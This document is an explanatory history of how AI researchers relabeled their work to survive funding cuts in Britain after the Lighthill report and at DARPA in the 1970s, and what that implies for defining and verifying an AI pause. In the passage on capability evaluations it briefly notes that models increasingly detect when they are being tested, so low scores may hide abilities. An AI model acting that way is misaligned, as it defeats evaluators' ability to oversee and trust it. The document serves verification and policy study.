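# Relabeling of research to survive funding cuts and what it means for enforcing an AI pause

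## What relabeling is, and what a pause on AI has to define

Relabeling is any change in how researchers describe their work that alters how a funder or regulator treats it. When money for artificial intelligence (AI) became scarce in the 1970s, and again after 1987, some researchers and funders kept work going under other names or for other stated purposes. This history is relevant to policy now because governments, companies and researchers are discussing a pause on AI, meaning a binding halt or limit, in one country or many, on developing more capable systems. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Whoever writes the rules for a pause has to define what it covers, and people who want to carry on could then try describing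 their work as something else.

### The 1984 panel

Relabeling was part of the idea of an "AI winter" from the start. At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), held during a boom, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott opened a panel by describing older researchers' worry that customers expected too much. The transcript was published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). McDermott asked the audience to suppose that within five years the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative had collapsed, Japan had given up its Fifth Generation computer project, every startup had failed and the big companies had lost interest. In the backlash, funding for the whole field dries up and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." McDermott added that some people called this condition the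 AI winter. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), links the phrase to "nuclear winter", the global cooling that scientists of the time thought a nuclear war might cause.

McDermott was making a forecast, and thought even a milder version of it unlikely, so his remark isn't evidence that anyone had renamed their work. Better evidence came near the end of the session, when an unnamed employee of a Fortune 50 company told the panel that the firm had an AI group of four, "but we're not claiming to do AI". It was already replacing the term "expert systems" with "knowledge systems", and trying to drop "AI" altogether. (An expert system is a program that applies hand-written rules taken from human specialists; it was the leading commercial form of AI in the 1980s.) Roger Schank, also of Yale, had just told the employee that "smart programmers" working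 on hard problems would be a more comfortable description than "AI group". Earlier, a mathematician in the audience had recalled that many new PhDs in mathematics could not find jobs in the late 1960s, and repeated a joke from those years: "Find what else to call yourself." The mathematician advised AI researchers to try "computer scientist" first and, if that failed, "mathematician".

The employee's account is a single anonymous report, but it describes the firm changing its vocabulary in 1984, when money was plentiful, to keep expectations down. Relabeling can therefore begin before any funding cut, to protect a reputation.

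It was also not always clear what the old label covered. Schank told the panel that his new company made educational software that drew on some ideas from AI research but had no AI in it. A colleague replied, "Oh, sort of like expert systems, huh?" Expert systems were the industry's main product, and if leading researchers could joke about whether they were AI at all, people could drop the label without necessarily lying.

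### AI winters and their dates

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in artificial intelligence. The usual account has two of them, with some variation in the dates:

- **1973:** In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill delivers a report that criticizes much of the country's AI research.
- **1974–1980:** The first AI winter, in the usual telling.
- **1983:** DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, starts the Strategic Computing Initiative, with large sums for AI.
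- **1984:** The AAAI panel meets in Austin.
- **1987:** The market for specialized AI computers collapses, and at the end of the year DARPA abandons its flagship project for a self-driving land vehicle.
- **1987–1993, or 1987–2000:** The second AI winter. Haigh treats it as a slump of two decades.

Historians agree much more about the second period than about the first. Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. Haigh has several kinds of evidence for the later slump. For example, *Between the Booms*, also in Communications of the ACM, reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999.

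Some of this evidence counts uses of the label rather than the amount of research. Haigh also uses Google's record of words in printed books, in which mentions of "artificial intelligence" had fallen by 2010 to less than a third of their peak. This count cannot separate work that stopped from work that was relabeled, and Haigh writes that some system development groups inside companies "continued under other names". An AI winter is therefore partly a decline in research and partly a decline in the use of a phrase, in proportions that have to be determined for each episode.

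### Renaming, reframing and redirection

"Relabeling" covers three different things, which an invented example can help distinguish. Suppose a university group applies for three years of funding for a project called "Artificial Intelligence: General Methods of Planning", just after the funder has stopped paying for AI. The group wants to write a program that works out the steps for a robot arm to rearrange a set of objects, and hopes to learn from it how any machine might plan.

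*Renaming* means changing what the work is called without changing the work. The group retitles the proposal "Knowledge-Based Planning Systems", deletes every mention of "artificial intelligence", and resubmits it. The staff, the program, the experiments and even the stated aim stay the same.

*Reframing* means changing the stated purpose of the work while changing the work itself little or not at all. The group now writes that its program will help the navy load supply ships. It adds a page about cargo and changes one of its twelve test problems from blocks to crates. The theory and the other eleven problems stay the same.

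*Redirection* means the work itself changes to fit the new name or purpose. The group stops its general work on planning and spends the three years on a loading program for one class of ship, built around the dimensions of those ships' holds and of little use for anything else.

All three have counterparts in current grant writing. In Government Executive (2026), a researcher gives an example of only renaming, describing grants that "say everything but 'climate change'", plainly study its impacts, and get through with no problem. Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?* gives an example of reframing, in which geneticists call their genomics studies "disease research" or suggest applications to cancer when the link is tangential. Both articles present such tailoring as something scientists have always done.

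Relabeling is also common. In a nationally representative survey of US academic scientists by SciOPS, a survey project at Arizona State University, 55% reported editing keywords in research proposals. Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* adds that almost half had reframed research topics and more than a third had abandoned plans on at least one topic. These answers don't show how much the research changed, because a scientist who reports reframing a topic may have rewritten a paragraph or given up an experiment.

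For anyone who wants to restrict research, this difference matters most, because a restriction is meant to stop or reduce certain work. If the planning group renames or reframes its project, the funder's list of grants no longer shows any AI, but the same people write the same program and learn the same things from it. If the group redirects its project, it stops doing general research on planning, which is roughly what the funder wanted. Redirection can still disappoint a regulator, since the group keeps its skills and may go back to its old question when the rules relax.

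Researchers have good reason to avoid redirecting their work. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how scientists respond to money earmarked for particular topics. He found that it took substantial funding to move a scientist even to a marginally different topic. Myers studied inducements, so the result does not apply directly to prohibitions. Still, if changing the work is expensive and changing its description takes an afternoon, relabeling is likely to be common wherever the people who read proposals will accept it.

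### Five ways to say what a pause covers

Whether a new description gets a project past a restriction depends largely on what the restriction refers to. There are five main things a pause on AI could refer to.

| The rule refers to | Example | What somebody has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A name | No research on machine learning | Whether the work counts as machine learning |
| A stated purpose | Research for medical diagnosis may go on; research for general-purpose AI may not | What the researchers are trying to do |
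| An expected result | No research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable | What the work would lead to, before anyone has done it |
| A reported number | Developers must declare any training run that they estimate at more than 10²² operations | Whether the estimate is honest and complete |
| A quantity that outsiders measure | No more than 16 top-end AI chips in one place, except in facilities open to inspectors | How many chips there are, and where |

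A real agreement would mix these. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that uses all of them except the name. They left out the name because an agreement that prohibited only machine learning might encourage researchers to develop new kinds of AI that do not technically meet the definition. Their categories also overlap. For instance, they allow research on specific applications only if it does not advance general capabilities, so someone has to judge the expected result as well as the stated purpose.

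A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them little by little until the model does its task well, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes training compute as a key determinant of what a model can do, and proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block all training above a set amount of compute.

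Anyone who knows the equipment can easily estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and the number of seconds they run. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision that Scher and colleagues use as their standard. Sixteen of them perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, a training run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training, takes a hundred times as long, or about two years. In practice it would take longer, because chips do not work at full speed all the time.

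This arithmetic connects the last two rows of the table. Outsiders mostly have to trust the developer's figure for the number of operations in a training run, but an inspector can count chips. Somebody with only sixteen chips cannot carry out a very large training run in any reasonable time, whatever they call the work. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals.

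Compute is only a proxy for capability, though. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to set limits by what a trained system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. As training methods improve, the same number of operations also produces a more capable model. Because counting operations is not enough, their draft restricts research on methods as well as the size of training runs.

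A *capability evaluation* is a more direct measure. It tests what a finished model can do, whatever the model cost to train and whatever its makers call it. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as writing software or answering scientific questions, and score the results. Outsiders can in principle measure a score, just as they can count chips, but scores have weaknesses that chip counts do not. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that evaluators need access to the model, so the method cannot work where development is entirely secret. Models are also increasingly able to tell when they are being tested, and a low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability. Scher concludes that an unexplained rise in scores could be a sign that somebody is making progress, which would be grounds for further investigation but not proof of a violation.

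*Verification* means the methods one party uses to gain justified confidence that another is keeping to the rules. How hard it will be depends largely on which of the five kinds of definition is chosen. The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify, and lists computing power among the most promising things to check. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, covers three aims: finding out where AI chips are, confirming that they are not doing large-scale training, and certifying evaluations of models. None of these depends on a project's label. An inspector checking restrictions on research ideas, however, may have little to go on except code, notes and the researchers' own account of what they are doing.

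### The difference between a funding cut and a ban

The history of AI winters is hard to apply to a pause, because a funder that cuts AI research withdraws its support, while a government that imposes a pause forbids the work. After a cut, a researcher who finds money elsewhere has broken no rule, and retitling a proposal is at worst salesmanship. Under a pause, retitling could help conceal a crime. Other people would face risks too, because the draft by Scher and colleagues would bar states from assisting prohibited research by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

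Scher expects that making frontier AI research illegal would bring social stigma, less investment, and possibly prison sentences, and guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. The AI winters can't be used to test this estimate, because nobody in the 1970s or 1990s risked prison for AI research.

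Researchers who relabel their work after a funding cut still want colleagues to read it and funders to pay for it, so they leave proposals and papers behind, while people evading a ban have reason to leave as little evidence as possible. A funder that likes the research may also willingly accept a new title for it. Under an international pause, a national government could do the same for its own laboratories, and Scher's verification proposals assume that countries will not trust one another to enforce the rules at home.

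Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established AI companies, and academics or small groups working on their own. Relabeling would be most useful to the companies. They could lawfully keep running their existing models for customers, with the same staff and much of the same equipment, and could pass off forbidden research as part of that business. A secret state project would depend on staying hidden, so what it called its work would matter much less.

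## Britain after 1973: artificial intelligence becomes "knowledge-based systems"

In July 1972 James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for work on fluid flow, finished a survey of AI for the Science Research Council (SRC), the main public funder of British university science. The SRC published it in April 1973, and British AI research lost much of its public funding in the long slump that followed. When the government began to fund AI on a large scale again in 1983, it used the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS).

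### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted research into three categories according to its long-term motivation:

- **Category A, advanced automation:** machines that take over particular jobs from people in industry, the military, mathematics or science. Examples were speech recognition, machine translation, theorem proving and the assembly of products in factories.
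- **Category B, the bridge:** work meant to connect A with C, mostly by building robots. Lighthill defined a robot as a device that mimics some human abilities without replacing people in any useful activity. Most robots of the time played games, solved puzzles or stacked blocks on a table.
- **Category C, computer-based study of the central nervous system:** models of how brains and minds work, which researchers could compare with data from biology and psychology.

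Lighthill found respectable though disappointing progress in A and C, and much less in B. He blamed much of the disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. If a program can choose among ten moves at each step, there are 100,000 ways to take five steps and 10 billion ways to take ten. Programs had coped with this only where their authors had built in a lot of human knowledge about one kind of problem. A general-purpose problem solver, which Lighthill called "the coveted long-term goal" of the field, seemed to him as remote as ever.

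Lighthill's categories depended on motive, so the same topic could appear in two of them. He listed problem solving under A and B, scene analysis (working out what objects a picture contains) under B and C, and learning under A and C. A researcher whose program stacked imaginary blocks could therefore present it, unchanged, as a step toward automatic assembly (A) or as a model of how people plan (C). This kind of reframing would have been much harder if Lighthill had condemned all three categories.

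Lighthill himself expected a more demanding change, in which researchers would redirect their work. He predicted that the field would split over the next 25 years, with robots built as psychological models falling under category C and robots built for practical tasks under category A. He expected researchers in A to learn the technology and economics of the industries they served, and to work closely with control engineers.

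The scheme also affected which part of the field got credit for a success. Terry Winograd of MIT had recently written a program that could hold a conversation in English about blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired the program and acknowledged that it had encouraged robot builders, but he thought it contributed mainly to the psychology of language, in category C. Jackson similarly complained in *Reply to Lam*, part of a 1990 exchange about Lighthill's legacy, that once expert systems are filed under A, nobody can cite their success in defense of B.

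Lighthill may have got his scheme from the field he was reviewing. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, notes that Donald Michie, who founded AI research at Edinburgh and became Lighthill's most persistent critic, had drawn nearly the same diagram in a 1964 report on British computing. Michie's diagram was a dumbbell with automation and advanced computer science at one end, computer study of the nervous system at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. He placed "machine intelligence" in the automation end, near the bridge, so Britain's leading AI researcher had already classified his subject under a heading that was later approved.

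### Who commissioned the report

The SRC commissioned the report, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) and Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, part of an online archive on British research computing. Popular histories sometimes say that Parliament did. Lighthill wrote that the SRC's chairman had decided to commission it, and the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, identified the chairman as Brian Flowers.

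Michie (1990), in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, insisted that Flowers had done this on a personal basis, and cited Flowers's preface. By Michie's account, the SRC's governing Council had already commissioned, endorsed and published a June 1972 review of computing by its own specialists, which singled out machine intelligence for more support. Nobody referred Lighthill's report to the Council, so the SRC formally remained committed to the earlier review.

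Flowers most likely commissioned the report as chairman of the SRC, to help it deal with a growing number of applications for AI grants. Saying that the SRC commissioned it is imprecise but not badly wrong, especially since Agar shows that the SRC gave Lighthill some preliminary guidance. Lighthill had presented the report as the independent view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. According to Agar's archival notes, he charged a total of £491.40 for 39 days of work.

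If Michie is right, the SRC never adopted a formal policy against AI. Lighthill made no detailed, costed recommendations, and the published version omitted his comments on particular British research. According to Chilton Computing, senior academics and the SRC then had a "massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted almost a decade. This matters for relabeling because applicants faced skeptical reviewers and had no written definition of what those reviewers would refuse.

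### What closed and what survived

The best-known casualty was FREDDY, an experimental robot at Edinburgh that assembled objects under computer control. Michie recalls that when Lighthill visited in 1972, he asked to see the robot but did not want to see it operated or have the project leaders explain it. The project lost its support in February 1973, two months before the report was published.

A better description would probably not have saved FREDDY, because a new description is of little use to a project that the funder already knows by name. Lighthill had put the assembly of products in category A and thought it among the most promising areas there. The team's 1975 paper on the system was titled "A Versatile System for Computer-Controlled Assembly", which would have fitted category A easily. There is no sign that the team chose the title with Lighthill in mind, and the paper appeared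 in a journal called *Artificial Intelligence*.

Michie writes of a "wholesale shut-down" in which trained AI scientists lost their jobs and facilities, and says that most of them found places overseas. He does not say how many people this was. His own list of what Edinburgh was doing at the time also includes a good deal that lasted:

- Christopher Longuet-Higgins's Theoretical Psychology Unit laid the foundations for the university's later Department of Cognitive Science, and for a Centre for Cognitive Studies at Sussex.
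- Bernard Meltzer's Department of Computational Logic was the "seed-bed" of logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules as logical formulas and the computer works out what follows.
- James Howe's Bionics Research Laboratory carried on what the psychologist Richard Gregory had started before leaving for Bristol in 1970.

Much of this work already fitted A or C. Longuet-Higgins argued in a comment published with Lighthill's report that the main justification for AI was what it could reveal about human thought, which is close to the purpose of category C. He and the others had these interests before Lighthill wrote, so the fact that they kept pursuing them is not evidence of relabeling. Edinburgh also kept the old name. The University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* traces the work from an Experimental Programming Unit in 1963, through a Department of Machine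 Intelligence and Perception, to a Department of Artificial Intelligence that Howe headed for many years. The evidence that British researchers renamed their work in the 1970s is therefore thin. Many left, and others carried on with work that was still tolerated after the report.

Lighthill's report was only one source of trouble. The Royal Society describes friction within Michie's department over administration and access to computers, serious enough that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group out. The sociologist James Fleck, whose 1982 history Agar quotes, adds that departments with heavy teaching loads had become hostile to AI because of its concentration of talent, its publicity and its emphasis on research over teaching. In a letter of November 1982, Lighthill blamed the difficulties at Edinburgh for the departures of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, and said that the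 reorganization after his report had helped greatly. Neither he nor Michie was a neutral witness, but Gregory did leave before Lighthill had started his report.

### How IKBS got its name

The revival came from fear that Japan's Fifth Generation computer project would threaten British industry. The government responded with the Alvey program, named after John Alvey, the British Telecom executive who led the inquiry behind it. The program involved both companies and universities and was worth £350 million, or about £940 million in 2018 prices. It also covered software engineering, microchips and the "man-machine interface", so IKBS, as AI was now called, received only part of the money.

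*Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems (IKBS)* (Karen Sparck Jones, 1984) dates the first proposals to May 1982. They came from a subcommittee of the Science and Engineering Research Council (formerly the SRC). The Alvey Committee proposed a larger version that September.

Luke Georghiou of the University of Manchester, who helped write the official evaluation of the program, and Michie both say the name IKBS was chosen to avoid association with Lighthill's review. Georghiou calls it a "deliberately coined synonym for AI", and Michie writes that the organizers launched the initiative "in scrupulous avoidance" of the term "artificial intelligence". They disagree about who was responsible. Michie points to the Alvey officials and "their academic advisers from outside AI", who were sensitive to the effects of Lighthill's review. Georghiou says the name came from a group of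 leading AI academics, whom the program's director, Brian Oakley, called the "artificial intelligentsia". By 1981 they were ready to rehabilitate the subject, and they wanted to escape both the association with Lighthill and the looser label "expert systems".

The two accounts may be compatible. Michie describes the officials' motives but doesn't say who invented the term, and the research council's subcommittee made its IKBS proposals before the Alvey Committee made its own. AI researchers could have coined the name, and officials could have adopted it because it suited them. Either way, the funder took part in the relabeling, so nobody had to deceive it. One of its subcommittees made the first proposals under the new title, and the government then ran a program under it.

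The old term was still usable in British science policy. Agar's notes list an October 1982 report by Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, titled "Artificial Intelligence research in the UK", which recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Needham had written in 1973 that he basically agreed with Lighthill, but within months of the first IKBS proposals he was openly recommending more money for AI under its own name.

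The new term resembled Lighthill's vocabulary. He had written that all work in category A depended on a "knowledge base" stored in the computer, and that programs succeeded when they contained detailed knowledge of one subject. "Knowledge-based systems" described AI by the feature he had approved of, whether or not anyone planned it. The term quickly reached industry. In a report on expert systems for business managers, the Butler Cox Foundation (1983) called "intelligent knowledge-based systems" the most confusing topic in computing for management.

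### How much of the change was only a name

One way to tell whether research was renamed or redirected is to compare what Lighthill wrote about each kind of work with what happened to it under IKBS. The headings in the right-hand column come from Georghiou, and the remarks about planning and learning come from Michie.

| Kind of work | Lighthill's category in 1972 | Treatment under IKBS |
|---|---|---|
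| Logic and theorem proving | A | Own heading: logic programming |
| Speech and language | A, B and C | Own heading: speech and natural language |
| Vision | A, B and C | Own heading: image understanding and vision |
| Planning and search | A and B | Accepted, with a justification from operations research |
| Learning | A and C | Hard to accommodate |
| Robots combining hand and eye | B | No heading |

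(A fourth heading, knowledge-based systems, covered expert systems and similar programs.)

Lighthill had named four human abilities as typical subjects of category B: coordinating hand and eye, analyzing scenes, using language and solving everyday problems. Two returned as separate headings under IKBS. A third, problem solving, returned through planning and search, which researchers could justify by citing operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocating resources. For these areas, IKBS was mostly a new name, with some reframing.

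Machine learning was the main exception, according to Michie. He said that the program could not easily include it "without explicitly departing from Lighthill's legacy", and that individuals and companies without government funding had to mount "partial rescues". He thought the omission did damage. Most builders of expert systems got their rules by interviewing specialists, but Michie argued that people cannot describe much of what they know how to do. A skilled typist, for example, can type the alphabet in seconds but needs several minutes to label a diagram of the keyboard, and makes many mistakes. The machine-learning alternative was rule induction, in which a computer works out the rules from a record of the specialist's decisions. Michie reported that the largest expert system in the world in 1990, with more than 30,000 rules, relied on this method, and that nobody could feasibly have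 built it from interviews.

If this is right, the new name not only hid the old subject but also influenced which research the government paid for, and some researchers had to redirect their work or find money elsewhere. But Michie had a large personal stake in this claim. He had lost a department's worth of funding after Lighthill's report, and rule induction was his own specialty. He also worked at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, whose press had published the book he recommended as a model of the method.

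Lighthill's text only partly supports Michie. Learning was on the approved lists for both A and C, so an official could have funded it without contradicting the scheme. But Lighthill called efficient learning "somewhat elusive" and reported a general view that nobody would build a broad, self-organizing system in the twentieth century. Officials who avoided funding learning would have been following his pessimism rather than his categories. Georghiou's list has no heading for learning, which is consistent with Michie, but it doesn't show how much work on learning was done under other headings.

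### What the money achieved, and Lam's defense of Lighthill

A team from the universities of Manchester and Sussex evaluated the Alvey program while it was running, from 1983 to 1990. According to Georghiou's summary of the findings, the program largely met its technical goals, strengthened academic research in IKBS and gave British industry a new competence. The commercial results were poor. Academics complained about their industrial partners, and few firms were willing or able to use the research results. One project had to use British hardware that was far inferior to its American equivalent. Georghiou thinks the lack of commercial follow-up contributed to a second AI winter in Britain. The new name had helped AI researchers get public money again, but it had little to do with these problems.

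In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), Martin Lam, a former civil servant, asked whether AI was still promising too much "jam tomorrow". He also argued, in a passage that Michie quotes, that Lighthill's forecast could not have been self-fulfilling, because AI research was going on all over the world and good enough ideas would have succeeded somewhere else. Michie answered that this was no comfort to Britain, which had invested ten years in the subject and then lost many of its best people. The two were partly answering different questions, since Lam was considering whether Lighthill judged the science correctly and Michie was considering what the report did to research in Britain.

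In *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, Sparck Jones argued that critics of AI's slow progress forgot how few people worked on it. Cambridge had about 25 times as many graduate students in biology as in AI. Lam replied in the same piece that biology had attracted them by delivering results, and that nobody could test whether British AI would have thrived without the Lighthill report. He noted that in the United States, which had no such report, some market researchers had predicted annual AI sales of $4 billion by 1990, but the estimates had since fallen to hundreds of millions. Lam also defended choosing an outsider to judge the field, because insiders would be arguing for their own funding.

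His one concession about the three categories was that they matched Lighthill's verdicts "only too well". Lam also suspected that nobody had a precise idea of what AI was, and that this was holding the subject back. If AI meant any machine that did something people otherwise do with their minds, he wrote, it would have to include self-focusing cameras and ultimately all automation. He had seen an accounting package written in Prolog, a logic programming language popular in AI, and could not say whether it counted as AI. Users could not tell it apart from a similar package in Cobol, the ordinary language of business computing.

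## The Pentagon in the 1970s: basic research acquires a military purpose

American AI researchers had a written rule about what the military could not fund, while British applicants for AI grants after 1973 had to guess what skeptical reviewers would refuse. In November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from paying for research that had no clear connection to a military task. The amendment restricted research by its stated purpose, and it mattered to AI because the Pentagon's research agency (ARPA until 1972, then DARPA) funded most American work in the field.

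### The military case for AI before 1969

AI had a military justification long before the amendment. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, argued in 1964 that AI was a key to advanced command-and-control systems, which commanders use to follow events and give orders. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), this rationale covered work on problem solving, theorem proving, language, pattern recognition and graphics. At MIT, a large ARPA-funded computing project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. The AI work had few specific objectives, and leading researchers could treat it as having almost no immediate applications.

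The historian Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that ARPA also supported well-connected groups without formal competitive review or any commitment to deliver something specific. Licklider taught at MIT, joined ARPA, gave MIT a great deal of money, went back there to run the project he had funded, and later returned to ARPA. Haigh is inclined to see the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own interests. If he is right, the stated military purpose was already partly a formality in the 1960s.

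ARPA began to ask more of the laboratories in 1969, when Lawrence Roberts took over its computing office. He set up a formal AI program with its own budget line, which he then had to defend to the Department of Defense, the administration and Congress. He in turn wanted interim reports and more tangible results from the laboratories. According to the National Research Council, the Mansfield Amendment reinforced this change but was not its only cause.

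### What the amendment required

The amendment is a single sentence in *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which authorized about $7.2 billion for military research and development in fiscal year 1970. Less than eleven months later, the U.S. Congress passed a much softer version in *Public Law 91-441* (1970).

| | November 1969 | October 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Required connection | "a direct and apparent relationship" | "a potential relationship" |
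| Connection to what | "a specific military function or operation" | "a military function or operation" |
| Who decides | Not specified | The Secretary of Defense, whose opinion is enough |
| Money covered | Funds authorized by that law, for fiscal 1970 | Defense Department funds authorized by "this or any other Act" |

A research program might plan how a robot should move boxes from one room to another. Under the 1969 wording, its sponsor would have to show an obvious connection to a specific operation, such as moving ammunition around a depot. Under the 1970 wording, the Secretary of Defense would only have to think that automatic planning might one day help with something the military does. Very little computing research would fail that test. The later rule covered more money and had no end date, but it excluded much less.

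The strict test therefore applied to only one fiscal year's money, and that year was already more than four months old when the law took effect. Some histories obscure this. Haigh dates the legislation to 1973, and popular accounts often say the amendment required "mission-oriented direct research", a phrase that appears in neither law. It comes from the sociologist James Fleck, who used it in 1982 to describe where DARPA moved its money after the Lighthill report.

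DARPA's demand for relevance grew during the later 1970s, when the lenient version was the more recent law, so the wording of the statute can't explain much of the growth. The amendment probably had a more lasting effect on what officials expected to have to defend. The National Research Council reports that some of the military's support for basic research declined swiftly, and that Roberts and his successors now had to justify AI by its immediate usefulness to the military, which is more than the 1970 law demanded.

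Researchers could also look for a funder with no such rule. In the 1970 law, Congress called for more government support of basic research, with a larger share going through the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency. The Defense Department transferred several of its basic research programs in computer science to the NSF. But the NSF had little money for AI. *AI in the 80s* (1978), the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's private notes on a meeting of researchers and funders, lists $2.5 million for the year for the NSF program that supported AI, of which $150,000 went to work on music. ARPA was then considering adding roughly $3 million a year to its own AI spending.

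### SRI's robot becomes a repair adviser

The clearest case of relabeling comes from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the technical reports on a mobile robot that SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center studied from 1966 through 1972. Shakey could perceive its surroundings to a limited extent, find a route, and plan how to rearrange simple objects. The project had a military purpose even then. The center's stated aim was to develop "automatons capable of gathering, processing, and transmitting information in a hostile environment", which sounds like a description of a military scout. In practice, the center used the robot to study planning, vision and language.

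In *Consulting Systems*, a chapter of his history of AI, Nils Nilsson (2009), one of the project's leaders, recalls that the group then "cast about for ways to continue" its research on planning and vision while satisfying DARPA's interest in military applications. They "hit upon" the maintenance and repair of equipment. Their proposal argued that the military spent heavily on repairs and training, that human experts were scarce, and that the need "cannot be satisfied merely by writing more and better manuals" but required a sophisticated computer system.

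The system they proposed would teach an apprentice to take apart and reassemble a small air compressor. It would work roughly like this:

1. The apprentice asks aloud what to do next, using a small fixed vocabulary.
2. Speech recognition equipment turns the question into something the computer can use.
3. A planning program works out the next step.
4. A camera and vision software keep track of progress, and identify any part that the apprentice points to.
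5. The computer speaks its advice.

This was mostly reframing. The group wanted to continue two lines of research and looked for a military problem that needed both. The work changed somewhat, since the planner now had to advise a person instead of controlling a robot, and speech became part of the project. Nobody had to lie, because the armed forces had a lot of equipment to repair and a working adviser would have been useful to them.

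Researchers discussed this method openly among themselves. At the 1978 meeting, William Woods of the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) said that anybody who wanted to pursue a topic "should choose a goal on whose critical path it lies", meaning a goal that nobody can reach without researching that topic. Otherwise, Woods warned, researchers would be tempted to skip the hard part, because they could meet the specifications without it. Lenat recorded the advice in a file marked "please DO NOT circulate!"

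Woods's advice also shows how reframing can fail researchers. If a clever shortcut would satisfy the funder, the stated purpose starts to change the work. Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI for the Office of Naval Research, told the same meeting that speculative goals in long projects tend to become "almighty specs", and that researchers then sacrifice research to performance. He thought competition between groups made this worse.

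### From robots to naval databases

SRI also changed subjects. According to the National Research Council, Britain's Lighthill report raised questions in Washington, and the Defense Department set up its own panel to assess DARPA's AI program. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI because it had committed heavily to robots. The Lighthill report's influence is uncertain. Saul Amarel, a prominent American AI researcher, maintained that "it didn't affect this country", and the Shakey project had ended before the report was published.

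By the end of 1976, SRI was working on LIFER, a set of tools for building programs that answer questions typed in ordinary English. SRI used it in LADDER, which gave users access to naval databases. An officer could ask about ships in English instead of learning each database's commands. Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2009) lists SRI reports on the two systems from 1976 to 1980.

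Research on getting computers to answer questions in English had earlier served a civilian purpose. A few years before, Woods and colleagues at BBN had built LUNAR for NASA so that geologists could query data about moon rocks. At a conference in January 1971, LUNAR answered 78% of the geologists' questions. The main difficulties, such as working out the grammar of a sentence and what its words refer to, are much the same for questions about moon rocks and questions about ships.

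SRI's naval work redirected the laboratory as a whole, moving money and effort from robots to databases. For language specialists it was mostly reframing, because they could carry on with much the same research. LIFER was a general tool, and the subtitle of its manual, "A Guide to Building Practical Natural Language Interfaces", did not mention ships. The shift reduced robotics research, but it would not have satisfied a funder who wanted less general research on language.

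### The speech understanding program

The most expensive test of the new approach was a program to make computers understand continuous speech. Roberts started it in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Its chairman, J.R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had complained in print about the "mad scientist and untrustworthy engineers" who thought such a system possible. Roberts wanted a machine that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. An advisory board that included Licklider and Allen Newell, a founder of AI, proposed an easier target of 1,000 words on one narrow subject, with only a few speakers and no background noise.

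Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow with a second five-year project. The main contracts went to Carnegie Mellon University, SRI, BBN, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the System Development Corporation. At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems and BBN one. Nobody tested the system that SRI had developed with the System Development Corporation. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them, but DARPA and the researchers had not settled in advance how to run the tests. Some people, including managers at DARPA, concluded that the program had failed, and DARPA did not fund the second project.

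According to the National Research Council, the program ran for its planned five years but did not get a follow-on. Popular histories sometimes claim instead that DARPA felt cheated and canceled it in 1974. Losing the follow-on was still a serious cut, because the laboratories had reason to expect the money. Licklider later said that the project "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it", since it had not produced an impressive device to demonstrate.

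This was much closer to redirection than SRI's repair adviser was. ARPA had earlier paid for work on language as part of a very broad program. Now it wanted a specific kind of system, with a set vocabulary size, by a set date, and several laboratories organized their work around that target. Some of them resented it. When the 1978 meeting discussed a new joint program, Lenat argued that speech might provide "a nice umbrella" but would leave little that most AI researchers could use. He urged a colleague to help prevent "another 5year speech project like the last one".

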